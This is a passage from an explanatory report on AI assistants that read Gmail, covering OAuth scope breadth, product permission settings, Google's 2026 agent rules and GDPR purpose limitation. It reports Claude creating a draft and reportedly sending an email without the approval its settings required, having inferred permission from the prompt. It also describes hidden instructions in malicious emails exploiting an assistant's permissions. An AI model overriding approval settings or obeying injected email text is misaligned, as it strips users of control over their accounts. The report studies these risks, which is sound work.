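- a read-only scope for Google's whole cloud platform, which allows 565 operations across 27 services, 61 of which change something.

Someone worried about snooping should prefer the first, and someone worried about damage should prefer the second. Least privilege rules out anything broader than either, but it doesn't determine which of the two is better. That depends on which risk matters more, and the person whose data is at stake seems the right one to ask.

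A single privilege score would hide this decision. Microsoft rates its permissions from level 1 to level 4. In the two main kinds of authorisation, it gave the same level to between 67 and 74 percent of the pairs that Xu couldn't rank. In one case, one permission reaches 355 parts of the system and the other reaches 11, but both are at level 4 and either is enough for the task. Microsoft's levels also tied about 61 percent of the pairs that do have a correct order, so much of the problem is that the scale has only four levels.

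Xu gave six leading AI models a task and a list of grants that were all sufficient for it, some larger than necessary, and told them to choose the one with the least additional access. They chose a grant that contained no smaller sufficient grant 99.0 percent of the time, but chose the one that allowed the fewest operations only 74.1 percent of the time. In a separate test, in which every option was already minimal, the models chose the one that allowed the fewest operations 54.6 percent of the time when they saw only the permissions' names, and 79.9 percent when Xu also told them how many operations each allowed. Because the models chose from a list, whereas a working assistant has to write its own request, the results don't show how often assistants ask for too much. They do suggest that a permission's name is a poor guide to how much it allows, and Google's consent screen describes scopes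 to users without giving the number of operations each one allows.

Xu proposes showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. This could work well on a consent screen for BigQuery administrators. It would rarely matter for ordinary Gmail users, because reading scopes mostly nest, so the smallest sufficient one is clear.

The published tables list kinds of operation, such as "get a message", but not which messages, so they miss the bigger problem with mailboxes. By that measure, "gmail.readonly" closely fits the flight question, because the assistant has to get a message to answer it. The excess is in the number of emails the assistant can read, which the tables don't count. Xu acknowledges that the tables miss limits on particular items, and that the tasks were drawn from the tables rather than from real user requests. The 3.2 percent therefore describes Google's catalogue of permissions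 and doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT users meet the problem.

### Constant prompts or an invisible reviewer

Because a broad scope allows so much, the makers of assistants add their own controls. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 AI agents in commercial use as of April 2026. Users or administrators could configure the scope of access in 16 of them, approve actions as they came up in 15, and write rules in 14. Such controls are widespread, but these counts don't measure how well they work.

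For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) went through the permission settings of five products in May and June 2026: ChatGPT, its agent mode (in which the model operates a remote browser), Claude, Claude Cowork (which works with files on a computer) and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. They found that the products tended towards one of two extremes, either requiring the user to approve actions repeatedly or having software approve them in a way the user could barely see or control.

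ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked for approval of every action that its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to turn this off or approve actions in advance. In agent mode, they found no permission settings for the remote browser. ChatGPT opened Gmail and took other actions there without the approval required in ordinary chat. OpenAI's "Allow all actions" setting now lets some users avoid the prompts, but it moves them towards letting ChatGPT act without any approval.

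Claude let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the action as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt, though a chatbot's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence compared with the log. The researchers could find no way to stop Claude from skipping approval except by blocking the tool.

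An assistant asked for a draft has some reason to think it may create one, and a prompt at that point would add little. But the setting's name would lead users to expect a prompt. Treating a request as permission may also explain why 9to5Google described Claude sending an email without approval in August, contrary to Anthropic's stated default. This is only a guess, because Michael and Roesner saw the behaviour with a draft, before Claude could send anything.

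Codex had a clearly labelled automatic reviewer, but it was off by default and applied to all tools or none. In Claude Cowork, the researchers found no way within the app to take back access to a folder. New sessions started without that access, but old sessions kept it, and the user could reopen them at any time. ChatGPT's automatic checks sometimes reduced access, as when it refused to send an email because the text resembled an attack. All five products are closed, so the researchers could observe only what a user sees. They did so over a couple of weeks, and the software changes often.

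Michael and Roesner also summarise a survey of 18 web agents that Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang presented at the CHI conference in April 2026. Zhang and Wang found coarse permissions, and options for withdrawing access that were missing or deceptive. They also found a gap between what users approve and the wider access the system grants. The flight search has the same gap, because the user approves one search but the company keeps a token for the whole mailbox.

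Permission prompts are useful only if people stop to judge whether the access is needed. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access, meant to introduce "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access". Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission prompts, and they treat this as a sign that people approve broad access just to get on with their work. That is plausible, but an agent that asks only for sensible things would also have a high approval rate. We can't tell fatigue from good judgement without knowing how many of the approved requests were bad.

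### Google's November rules

A mail provider can also limit what every outside assistant does, whatever settings the assistant's maker chooses. From February 2027, outside AI agents must go through Google's servers to use Gmail and the company's other office programs. Google announced this rule on 24 November 2026 in *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control*. The servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and use tools.

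When someone connects an assistant to look up a flight, allowing only selected partners to send email removes one of the more dangerous permissions the task doesn't require. But an agent that can search and read email can still reach all 40,000 messages, which is also more access than the task requires.

Google will also enforce the restriction partly by contract. Smith explains that the older Gmail interface will still work for AI agents after February, but more slowly and in breach of Google's terms. An agent whose token allows sending will therefore still be technically able to send email. Google will at first rely on developers to declare that their product is an agent. It forbids them to disguise one and can cut off those who do. A token that couldn't send email would follow least privilege more closely.

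Developers have several objections. Smith objects that the Gmail server does too little. An agent can create a draft but can't revise it, so if the user wants a change, the agent has to write a second draft and leave the first one in the mailbox. It can't download attachments either. Some reasonable tasks need operations that the grant doesn't include, so a grant can be too small as well as too large. Allowing new drafts but not revisions reduces risk very little.

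Smith also points out that two agents granted identical scopes by the same user will have different powers if one of them belongs to a partner. This difference is hard to justify by least privilege, which ties access to the task. Google may still have good reasons to trust some companies more, such as having inspected their security.

Other critics focus on the cost. Lane (2026), in *Google Workspace Now Requires Agents To Use MCP*, describes the second half of the change as putting a price on scale. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Google Puts a Toll Gate on AI Agents*, writes that the biggest agents will start paying per request in April. An illustration gives the rate as $0.10 to $0.50 per thousand requests and shows Gemini already past the barrier. At the top rate, a question that takes five requests would cost a quarter of a cent. That is too little to discourage a single search, but the charges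 could add up for software that checks millions of inboxes all day. Parekh sees the rules as an opening bid.

*Google quer controlar como agentes de IA acessam o Gmail* (Fraga, 2026) also lists cost, restrictions and security among the criticisms. Most of the objections, including the backlash that The Information reported, come from people who build or buy agents and want them to do more. Nobody seems to have asked people who won't connect their email at all, and they might welcome the limits.

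### The case for broad access

The strongest defence of broad access is that no one can predict exactly what information an assistant will need. Suppose an airline moves a flight by two hours and announces the change in a second email, sent from a different address. If the user forwards only the original confirmation, or the assistant may read mail only from the first address, it will confidently give the wrong departure time. An assistant that can search the whole mailbox has a fair chance of finding both messages.

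Engineers from China Mobile, Huawei and the Chinese internet registry CNNIC make this argument more generally in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the working group that maintains OAuth. They see fundamental mismatches between OAuth and what agents need. A revision from the same month, *Authorization use cases* (Chen, 2026), explains that the exact permissions a task needs may become clear only as the agent plans and carries it out, and that agents hand parts of a job to other agents and work across systems with different owners. In partial support, Xu cites a formal argument by the computer scientist Fred Schneider that the minimum access a program needs can't be computed in general.

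Uncertainty about later needs justifies letting an assistant ask for more access later, not giving it everything from the start. Xu simulated step-by-step requests using 23,448 random sequences of two to eight operations, with each sequence confined to one Google service. A program that knew only the current step, and took the narrowest sufficient permission each time, ended up with the smallest grant for the whole sequence in 98.8 to 99.5 percent of cases. The sequences were artificial and never crossed between services, as planning a trip with mail, a calendar and a map would. The simulation also didn't count how often a person would have had to approve a request.

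Avoiding interruptions is still a strong argument for broad access. If people approve nearly every request and resent being asked, a series of narrow requests may give the assistant the same access as one broad grant, while also annoying them. But a broad grant stays open when nobody is using it, so a malicious email with hidden instructions for the assistant can exploit any permission the assistant holds, including those no task has ever needed.

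### Designs for narrower access

The simplest proposal is for an assistant to request more access only when it needs it, which the guidance for MCP already recommends. It would request "gmail.readonly" when the user first asked about an email and "gmail.send" when the user first wanted to send one. Each request would have an obvious reason, which seems to be what makes people comfortable. In Gmail, however, "gmail.readonly" gives access to every message, so this approach can separate reading from sending but can't let an assistant read an airline's email without also giving it access to a clinic's.

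That would take finer permissions. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system in which a user can write "grant access to calendar for July" and a language model turns it into a formal permission, which the user can check and edit. If the assistant tries to open anything outside that permission, the system blocks the attempt and shows what is missing. A similar permission for mail might cover messages from the last month that mention a booking, which would include the airline's second email and leave out most of the other 39,998.

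Permissions in this design can overlap, so users have to notice that deleting one may leave the same data open through another. The design also requires each application to describe its own data and enforce the limits, which Google would have to build for Gmail. Another company could build it instead, by holding the broad token itself and passing only the permitted messages to the assistant, but then that company would have access to the whole mailbox.

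Rules that users write once and reuse would reduce the number of prompts, but they may not suit every case they cover. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) discusses an earlier system called Janus, which turns a single decision into a broader rule. In tests with simulated users, those rules sometimes didn't fit later cases. "Always let the assistant read mail from the airline" is sensible for departure times, but less sensible once the airline has replied to the user's message about needing a wheelchair. A rule that tells the assistant to ask first avoids this problem but brings the prompts back.

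Parkinson and colleagues propose giving an assistant a small baseline of access and a budget for borrowing more. It can borrow permissions for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner, and each one draws on the budget, which refills. More powerful permissions use more of the budget, with suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Permissions also use more as the assistant approaches a combination that it must never have. In their example, that combination is sensitive data, material from untrusted outsiders, and a channel for sending or changing things. Having one of the three multiplies the amount used by 1.5, and having two multiplies it by 3. The assistant can't get the third, however much of its budget remains.

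This would severely limit email assistants. A mailbox is full of sensitive data, and any stranger can put a message in it, so reading mail uses up two of the three. The assistant couldn't then send a reply in the same session. Giving back its access to the mailbox wouldn't help, because the system assumes, correctly, that the assistant still has the text it read in its context. The rule would block many attacks, but it would also block replying to mail, one of the main things people want an email assistant for. An owner could choose a milder rule, but consumers don't have the security department that the proposal expects to set these limits. Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested the scheme and say that how well it would work is an open question.

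Of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, twelve try to spare users effort, eleven define their permissions with some formal rigour, and twelve enforce them by fixed rules or the user's own decisions rather than an AI model's judgement. None does all three, which shows how hard they are to combine. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and the commercial products are mostly better at this.

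The review also found that all but one of the 21 systems assume the agent and its provider aren't malicious. Most are meant to protect users from hidden instructions and the model's own mistakes. The exception, GAAP, also considers users who don't want private data to reach the provider's servers. People who refuse to connect Gmail because they have begun to see OpenAI or Google as a data collector share that concern. If Gmail enforced a narrow permission, such as access to a month of travel bookings, it would help these people too, because OpenAI couldn't fetch anything else. A permission prompt inside ChatGPT wouldn't help them, because OpenAI controls when it appears.

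## What purpose limitation requires of an assistant that reads email

A Gmail permission determines which messages a company can fetch, but not what the company does with them afterwards. Under the same permission, the company could use a hotel confirmation to answer a question, train a model or sell luggage. Purpose limitation governs later use, and it is binding law in the European Union and the United Kingdom. California has a similar rule, but US federal law has no general version and mostly holds companies to their own promises.

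### The text of the rule

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), covers companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever the companies are based. Article 5(1)(b) allows an organisation to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and forbids later processing that is incompatible with those purposes. A purpose is specified if the company has defined it in enough detail to tell which uses fall outside it, and explicit if the company has stated it in words people can understand. To be legitimate, it must also be lawful, however clearly the company describes it.

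Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Principles of Data Protection* that a company must determine its purposes when it collects data, so it can't gather mail first and look for uses later. The commission's view matters here because Google and several other American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin.

Article 5(1)(c), the data minimisation rule, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of processing. Necessity depends on the purpose, so a vague purpose weakens this rule too. An assistant looking for a hotel booking needs the hotel's confirmation, not a letter about a biopsy, but if its purpose is to know the user better, both are arguably necessary.

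A new use doesn't have to match the original purpose exactly. Unless the company has consent or a specific law to rely on, Article 6(4) tells it to consider, among other things:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one;
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the person;
- the nature of the data, especially whether it concerns health or another sensitive subject;
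- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.

The article does not assign weights to the factors. The EU's Court of Justice explained their aim in a 2022 case about Digi, a Hungarian internet provider that had copied customer records into a test database after a technical fault. The court looked for a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the two purposes, so that the new use stays within what customers can legitimately expect. Testing and fixing errors could meet this standard, but keeping the copy after the tests were finished broke a separate rule that limits how long companies may store data.

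Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the company must be able to prove that the user consented. The company must also present the request separately from other terms and make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. If the company makes a service conditional on consent to something the service doesn't need, the consent is probably not freely given.

Tapping "Allow" on Google's consent screen is a clear and reversible act, but the screen describes operations, such as reading mail, and a user can agree to an operation without agreeing to every purpose it might serve. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, made a similar distinction for banking apps in 2020. Customers who agree under payments law to give an app access to their account are making a contract, and the Board doesn't treat that as consent under the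 GDPR.

The GDPR allows processing that is necessary for a service the user has requested, so a company may not need consent for its assistant to look up a booking. If it does rely on consent, it will generally need to ask again before using the data for something else.

### What the 2026 reforms would change

By early December 2026 the EU had not changed any of these rules. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, explains that negotiations between the institutions can begin only when the European Parliament has a position too.

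Talks within Parliament have stalled. *Digital Omnibus*, from Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation that favours the reform, attributes the pause to divisions within the EPP, the largest political group. A joint draft from two parliamentary committees in June had largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

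A Council draft from May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept the ban on incompatible uses word for word but changed the treatment of archiving, research and statistics, which would count as compatible without the Article 6(4) test. That could tempt a company to describe a study of its customers' mailboxes as research. To prevent this, the draft required research to be independent and to aim at society's general knowledge, and stated that a company's own description of its work is not enough. The October position has since replaced this draft.

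Most of the argument is about a different article, the Council's proposed Article 88bis on personal data processed "in the context of AI". The campaign group noyb (2026), founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, objects to it because, in its reading, companies would automatically have an overriding "legitimate interest", a legal ground that requires no consent. Schrems calls this "digital expropriation".

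If noyb is right, a company could more easily defend training a model on retrieved emails without asking for consent. It would still have to keep to a compatible purpose, because purpose limitation applies even when a company has a legal ground. The May draft was also more qualified than noyb's description of the October text. It allowed companies to rely on legitimate interest "where appropriate", unless a person's rights overrode that interest, and it left the GDPR's other principles in force. If the final text dropped those qualifications, more of noyb's alarm would be justified.

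### From a hotel booking to a shopping suggestion

Suppose someone connects Gmail to an assistant and asks which hotel they booked in Lisbon. The assistant finds the confirmation, which gives the dates, lists two adults and a baby, and notes a request for a step-free room. The provider had told the user it would read mail to answer questions. Three weeks later, the user opens the assistant's shopping page and sees travel cots and folding ramps, which the provider suggested based on the confirmation.

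Both uses involve the same holiday, but the relevant legal link is between their purposes. The user wanted to retrieve a fact, while the provider wants to influence a purchase. If the user had asked what to pack, suggesting a cot would have been part of the answer. A reminder about check-in time would also be close to the original request. The shopping page is further from it, and further still if shops pay to appear there.

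**Context.** The recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of the GDPR, refer to what people reasonably expect from their relationship with the company. This user gave the assistant access to a private email archive to get one answer, and had been told it would use the archive to answer questions. Some users surely expect an assistant with memory to use what it has learned, as the provider could argue, but an interest in having it remember previous answers doesn't clearly extend to product recommendations.

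**Nature of the data.** The step-free room in the hotel booking may reveal a disability. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the Court of Justice held that data can count as sensitive even if it reveals something sensitive only indirectly. The folding ramps suggest that the provider has inferred a disability. It would normally need explicit consent to use health data, regardless of the other four factors. The confirmation also contains information about the second adult and the baby.

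An unwanted cot on a shopping page is a small nuisance, but it could matter more if a colleague sees the screen before the user has told anyone at work about the baby. The user may also wonder what else the provider has taken from the mailbox, though that is arguably a reaction to discovering the use rather than a consequence of it.

Pseudonymisation is a weak safeguard here, because the suggestions have to reach the same user. The provider could reduce the data to "travelling in June", discard everything about health and children, delete the label after the trip and not share it with advertisers. A clear switch would also help, particularly if it were off by default.

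The use described here is probably incompatible with the original purpose. The link between the two purposes is weak, it is doubtful that users would expect the use, and the inference about disability would be hard to defend at all. A regulator might reasonably find the use compatible if the provider stored only "travelling in June", set the note to expire promptly and took no payment from shops. The provider could avoid most of this uncertainty by asking a separate question, such as "May we use your bookings to suggest products?", and respecting a refusal.

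### Is "to help you" a purpose?

The provider in the example had promised to use mail for answering questions. A lawyer might advise it to state a broader purpose next time. If the provider had said at the start that it would read mail "to help you" or "to personalise your experience", it could have argued that shopping suggestions were within the original purpose and that Article 6(4) therefore did not apply.

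In a 2013 opinion on purpose limitation, the Article 29 Working Party, the group of European regulators that the EDPB later replaced, gave a very similar phrase, "improving users' experience", as an example of a purpose that would usually be too vague without more detail. The opinion predates the GDPR, but the law it interpreted also required purposes to be "specified, explicit and legitimate".

The main reason to reject such phrases is that they exclude almost nothing. Nearly any use of a mailbox could help its owner in some way, including uses that mainly help the company. Data minimisation then fails too, since any message might be useful one day. The Court of Justice has resisted such open-ended use in cases about Meta, the owner of Facebook. In 2023 it doubted that personalised content was necessary to provide a social network, even if users found it useful. In 2024 it held that data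 minimisation prevents Meta from targeting advertising with all the personal data it holds, without limits on time or type of data.

A serious objection is that the maker of a general-purpose assistant can't list every task beforehand, because the same assistant may help with a parcel in the morning and a tax return in the afternoon. Few people would read a notice that tried to list them all. The 2013 opinion accepted that how much detail is needed depends on the context, and that too much can be counterproductive. Human assistants also work without a complete list of permitted tasks, and most know that being asked to book a flight doesn't entitle them to sell the itinerary.

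That comparison suggests a better wording. The user's request can supply the detail that the company couldn't provide in advance.

| Stated purpose | Finding the hotel | Finding a late parcel | Offering unrequested prompts | Choosing products for a shopping page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "To help you" | Covered | Covered | Covered | Arguably covered |
| "To personalise your experience" | Unclear | Unclear | Covered | Arguably covered |
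| "To carry out the requests you make" | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| "To find travel bookings" | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The wording "to carry out the requests you make" is broad enough for a general-purpose assistant, and the user and the company can both check whether a use falls within it by looking at what the user asked. It seems specific enough to count as a purpose, although no court has ruled on it. It doesn't cover features that act before the user asks for anything, such as the prompts ChatGPT can suggest based on connected accounts, so the company would need to state another purpose for those.

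The phrase "to personalise your experience" also leaves out what the company will personalise. It could be answers, advertisements or prices, and a user might welcome personalised answers but object strongly to personalised prices.

### The people who wrote the emails

In the earlier example, a user's sister received news of a gambling debt by email. If she described her own debts in her reply, an assistant that retrieves the thread also processes her personal data. She hasn't seen a consent screen and may never have used a chatbot.

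The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities, so a user doesn't breach it by keeping or searching a sister's emails. The exemption doesn't cover a company that provides the means to do this, so the assistant's maker needs its own legal ground for processing the sister's data. It doesn't have her consent or a contract with her, so the most likely ground is legitimate interest. To rely on it, the company must have a genuine interest, need the data to serve that interest, and check that the sister's interests don't override it.

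If a woman emails her sibling and the sibling's assistant later finds that message to answer the sibling's question, this use would often satisfy purpose limitation, because people know that recipients search their mail. The company that runs the assistant would normally also have to tell her that it holds her data, but the GDPR waives this duty when informing her would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Contacting everyone who had ever emailed a user would be laborious and could alarm them.

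Processing sensitive information is harder to justify. If the sister mentions her antidepressants, the company needs her explicit consent or one of a short list of exceptions, and none clearly applies. Under the 2023 Meta ruling, if a company collects data in bulk and can't separate out the sensitive items, a single one brings the whole set under the prohibition on processing sensitive data. Applied literally, this could create legal problems for any webmail service that offers search. Regulators haven't taken it that far, but nobody has clearly resolved the question for assistants.

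The Council of the EU's May draft would have created an exception for sensitive data that turns up incidentally when companies develop or operate AI. Its recitals excluded data collected through prompts from this exception. When an assistant retrieves an email and adds it to the model's context, the email arrives alongside the prompt but the user didn't type it, so it is debatable whether the exclusion would apply.

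The closest official guidance is about banking. When someone connects a bank account to a budgeting app, the app also sees the names of people who have paid them or received money from them. In its 2020 guidelines on payment services, the EDPB called these people "silent parties". It accepted that an app may process their data, on the ground of legitimate interest, to provide the service its customer wants, but not for anything else unless a law permits it. The Board ruled out the Article 6(4) test as a basis for other uses. It also ruled out consent, because the app couldn't seek it without processing more of the person's data.

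By analogy, an assistant could read the sister's email to answer a question but couldn't use it to choose advertisements or train a model. A company could contest the comparison, because email is messier than a list of payments and the guidelines don't mention it. But purpose limitation protects correspondents better than consent does, because it applies to them even though nobody asked their permission. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, and in its amended version the rule explicitly covers data collected "whether from the data subject or otherwise".

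### Joining data inside one company

The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies that the European Commission designates along with their most important services. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from a designated service with data from its other services, or use the data across services that it provides separately, unless it has offered the user a specific choice and the user has given consent that meets the GDPR's standard. If the user refuses, the company may not ask again for the same purpose more than once within a year.

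Under the Act, gatekeepers are also expected to offer a less personalised but equivalent alternative to people who refuse. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million because it had made users choose between consenting to have their data combined for advertising and paying for a subscription.

The Commission designated Google Search and YouTube in September 2023, so Google needs users' consent under Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act if it combines data from those services with Gmail data in the EU, as Personal Intelligence does in the United States. Gmail was also large enough to qualify, but the Commission accepted Google's argument that it was not an important gateway between businesses and consumers, and did not designate it. The Gemini app was not on the 2023 list either. Under those designations, Article 5(2) doesn't cover a connection between Gmail and Gemini alone, which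 is the connection most likely to worry someone about their email.

Germany partly filled the gap in October 2023, when its competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, accepted commitments from Google to give users a choice about combining data across more than 25 services, including Gmail and Google Assistant, that the European designation did not cover. The Commission did not designate OpenAI or Anthropic as gatekeepers in 2023 or 2024, so the GDPR is the main limit on what data they combine.

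### What a Californian would expect

California's privacy law requires a business to limit its use of personal information to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate. Under regulations in force since March 2023, the purpose must also match the consumer's reasonable expectations or be compatible with the context of collection. The regulations list five things that shape expectations:

- the relationship between the consumer and the business;
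- the type, nature and amount of information;
- its source, and how the business collected it;
- how specific, prominent and clear the business's disclosures were;
- how far the consumer can see that other companies are involved.

In one example from the regulations, which closely resembles the email problem, a communication app asks for a consumer's contact list so that they can call a particular person. The consumer would expect the business to use the list to connect that call. Similarly, a user who connects Gmail to find a hotel would expect the assistant to find the hotel, and a business would probably need consent to use the confirmation for shopping suggestions. The law also treats the contents of email as sensitive unless the business was the intended recipient, so consumers have a right to limit some uses of them.

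The test's advantage is that it depends on what people expect instead of how a privacy policy is worded. Its weakness is that companies help shape the expectations they are judged by. A prominent notice about shopping suggestions would change what a reasonable user expects, and if every assistant made such suggestions, users might come to expect them without any notice. California regulators can resist this to some extent, because a use must also be necessary and proportionate.

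California has begun to enforce purpose limitation. In July 2025 its attorney general announced a $1.55 million settlement with Healthline, a health information website, over allegations that included a breach of this rule. Healthline had shared article titles with advertisers, including some that suggested the reader had already received a diagnosis. The attorney general did not think people who read such pages for information would expect that kind of sharing.

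### Unrollme and the receipts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has dealt with a company that obtained mailbox access for one purpose and used it for another. Unrollme offered to list people's email subscriptions and help them unsubscribe, which required access to their email. Its parent company, Slice Technologies, sold market research based on what people bought.

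Unrollme collected electronic receipts from users' mailboxes and shared them with Slice, which used anonymised versions in the products it sold. A receipt could contain a name, addresses and the items purchased. In April 2017 *The New York Times* reported that Uber had bought data from Slice based on receipts from its competitor Lyft, and many Unrollme users learned how the free service made money.

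The FTC's complaint of August 2019 focused on the messages Unrollme showed people who had declined to grant access. In one, the company said it only wanted to look for newsletters and promised, "we'll never touch your personal stuff". The FTC alleged that this was deceptive. The settlement, which became final that December, imposed no fine but required Unrollme to stop misrepresenting its use of data and to notify users who had signed up after seeing such messages. Unrollme and Slice also had to delete those users' stored receipts unless the users expressly agreed to let the companies keep them.

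The FTC's case rested on the company's false reassurance. Unrollme's privacy policy had disclosed in general terms that it could sell non-personal information, and the FTC did not establish that selling purchase data from an inbox a company was asked to tidy is unlawful in itself. The FTC would have found it harder to pursue a company that relied on its policy and said nothing more. Under the GDPR, a regulator could also have asked whether market research was compatible with the original purpose of unsubscribing users from newsletters, and the two seem to have little connection.

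Unrollme also shows why someone who hesitates at a request for email access may be reasoning well. When people declined access, the company showed them a misleading message that described its purpose more narrowly, but it did not change how it used the data. In February 2024 the FTC recognised the version of this problem that arises after people have agreed, warning AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to permit new uses of data they already hold could be unfair or deceptive.

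### Google's rules for other companies

In 2019, Google introduced tighter rules for apps that read Gmail. Its "Limited Use" requirements are a private form of purpose limitation and cover outside companies that use Gmail's most sensitive permissions. Those companies may use the data only to provide or improve features that are visible to users and prominent in the app. They may not use it for advertising, to assess creditworthiness, or to supply data brokers. They may transfer it only for a few reasons, such as providing the feature, security and legal compliance.

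The rules also apply to data that a company has aggregated, anonymised or derived from the mail. An app with Unrollme's old business model couldn't avoid them by removing names from receipts before selling the data. Google also tells developers not to "future proof" their access by requesting data for features they haven't built, which discourages them from preparing for scope creep.

In the hotel confirmation example, Google's Limited Use policy clearly bars an outside assistant from making sponsored suggestions. It is less clear whether the policy bars unsponsored ones, because a shopping page inside the assistant is a visible feature that a company could call prominent. How the feature relates to the reason for collecting the data would still matter under the GDPR, which may therefore forbid something that Google's policy allows.

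Google can cut off a developer that breaks the policy, which is a faster remedy than most regulators have, but users depend on Google to notice and act. The rules Google announced in November 2026 narrow the permitted purpose further, to tasks that users have actively authorised. This is close to the wording in the third row of the table of purposes above.

### What regulators have told the makers of agents

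The UK's Information Commissioner's Office published an early assessment of AI agents in January 2026. It warned that companies may define purposes too broadly to accommodate open-ended tasks, and that agents may process more information than their instructions require. Both risks apply directly to email assistants. The office added that personal assistants concentrate personal information in one place. Its examples of poor design included systems with no clear purpose and systems connected to databases they didn't need.

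According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's account, the ICO wanted companies to avoid catch-all purposes and not to process information "just because" it might be useful. It also suggested letting users choose which tools and databases an agent can reach. Data Protection Report (2026), another law firm's account, describes the temptation to set purposes too broadly or give agents unrestricted access. The ICO stated that its report was not formal guidance, so a company can't treat these remarks as a compliance checklist, but they show what the regulator is likely to ask about. William Malcolm, an ICO executive director, said in an ICO statement (2026) that the public "needs assurances" before trusting agents with personal information.

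The ICO also listed permission structures and data access protocols among the tools that could support data protection. It called for research into how much personal information agents need. It did not propose making general-purpose agents unlawful on the grounds that their tasks are open-ended, so a company could still argue for a broad purpose if the user's requests limit that purpose.

The EDPB has been less direct about agents. In April 2025 it published a report on privacy risks in language models by an outside expert, Isabel Barberá, which includes a worked example of an assistant that manages travel and schedules. The Board commissions such reports but does not adopt them as its own position. In February 2026 it formally addressed the law itself, in a joint opinion on the Digital Omnibus with the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's institutions.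 Lexgo, a Belgian legal news service, summarises the opinion as conditional support, with serious reservations and, in places, firm opposition.

In October 2025, Germany's data protection authorities addressed the technology more directly in joint guidance on systems that retrieve documents and pass them to a language model, as an email connector does. The authorities accepted that retrieval can make answers more accurate, but still saw difficulties with transparency, purpose limitation and people's rights over their data. An assistant might answer a question about the Lisbon hotel accurately, but its provider could still use the confirmation for another purpose afterwards.

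### Where purpose limitation and least privilege part

Least privilege limits what a program can access, while purpose limitation restricts what a company may use the data for, so an assistant can satisfy either one without satisfying the other.

| Access | Used only to find the booking | Also used for shopping suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| One forwarded confirmation | Meets both principles | Meets least privilege, probably breaks purpose limitation |
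| The whole mailbox | Breaks least privilege, can meet purpose limitation | Breaks least privilege, probably breaks purpose limitation |

The top right case is easy to overlook. A user who forwards only one email has protected the rest of the mailbox, but that email still mentions the step-free room and the baby, so better permissions wouldn't prevent the folding ramps.

In the bottom left case, a company holds a token that gives access to 40,000 messages and keeps its promise to fetch only the one it needs. Nothing it does is incompatible with its purpose, but a thief who stole the token, or a new owner with different plans, would have access to all of them. The promise gives no protection against the thief, and the user would need a regulator or a court to hold the new owner to it.

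A broad token doesn't automatically breach the GDPR's data minimisation principle in Article 5(1)(c), because a company hasn't collected a message it never fetches. But Article 25 requires companies to process only necessary data by default, and this duty also covers how accessible the data is. A regulator could use it to ask why an assistant that only looks up bookings also has permission to send and delete mail. An outside developer could partly defend broad reading access on the grounds that Google offers no narrower scope for reading mail, but this would be a poor defence for Google, which sets the scopes.

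Users can check their Google Account to see which permissions an assistant has, but the account doesn't record why the company used a particular email, so they can't verify for themselves that it kept to the agreed purpose. Unrollme's users couldn't have learned about Slice by checking its permissions, because tidying an inbox and collecting receipts both require a program to read the mail.

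## Complaints and incidents involving connected accounts

A list of permissions doesn't show what a company does with the mail it reads, so people often first learn about it from an angry post or a news story. These reports are good evidence of how people reason about access, because the writers usually explain what they thought they had agreed to and what upset them. They don't reliably show how many people feel the same way, because people rarely post when an assistant does only what they expected, such as looking up a hotel booking.

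### Had Google switched on access to Gmail?

On 19 November 2025 the blogger Dave Jones warned Gmail users on X that Google had "automatically OPTED IN" everyone to let Gmail train AI models on their private messages and attachments. TechSpot reported that the security company Malwarebytes had read Gmail's settings the same way. Google replied two days later that it hadn't changed anyone's settings, that the features in question had existed for many years, and that it did not train its Gemini model on Gmail content.

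The three settings control "smart features", Google's name for functions that process a user's mail. None of them controls AI training. According to TechSpot, one setting covers functions such as spell checking, spam filtering and automatic sorting. The other two are in a separate menu. Google says one lets its office programs use the content, for example to copy a flight from an email into the calendar, and the other extends this to products such as Maps, Wallet and the Gemini app.

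Jones had put several claims into one warning, and they don't stand or fall together.

| Claim | Google's reply | How it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| These settings let Google train Gemini on people's mail | It does not train on Gmail content | False. Jones and Malwarebytes relied on the wording of a menu, and Google's terms for Gemini inside Gmail rule out such training |
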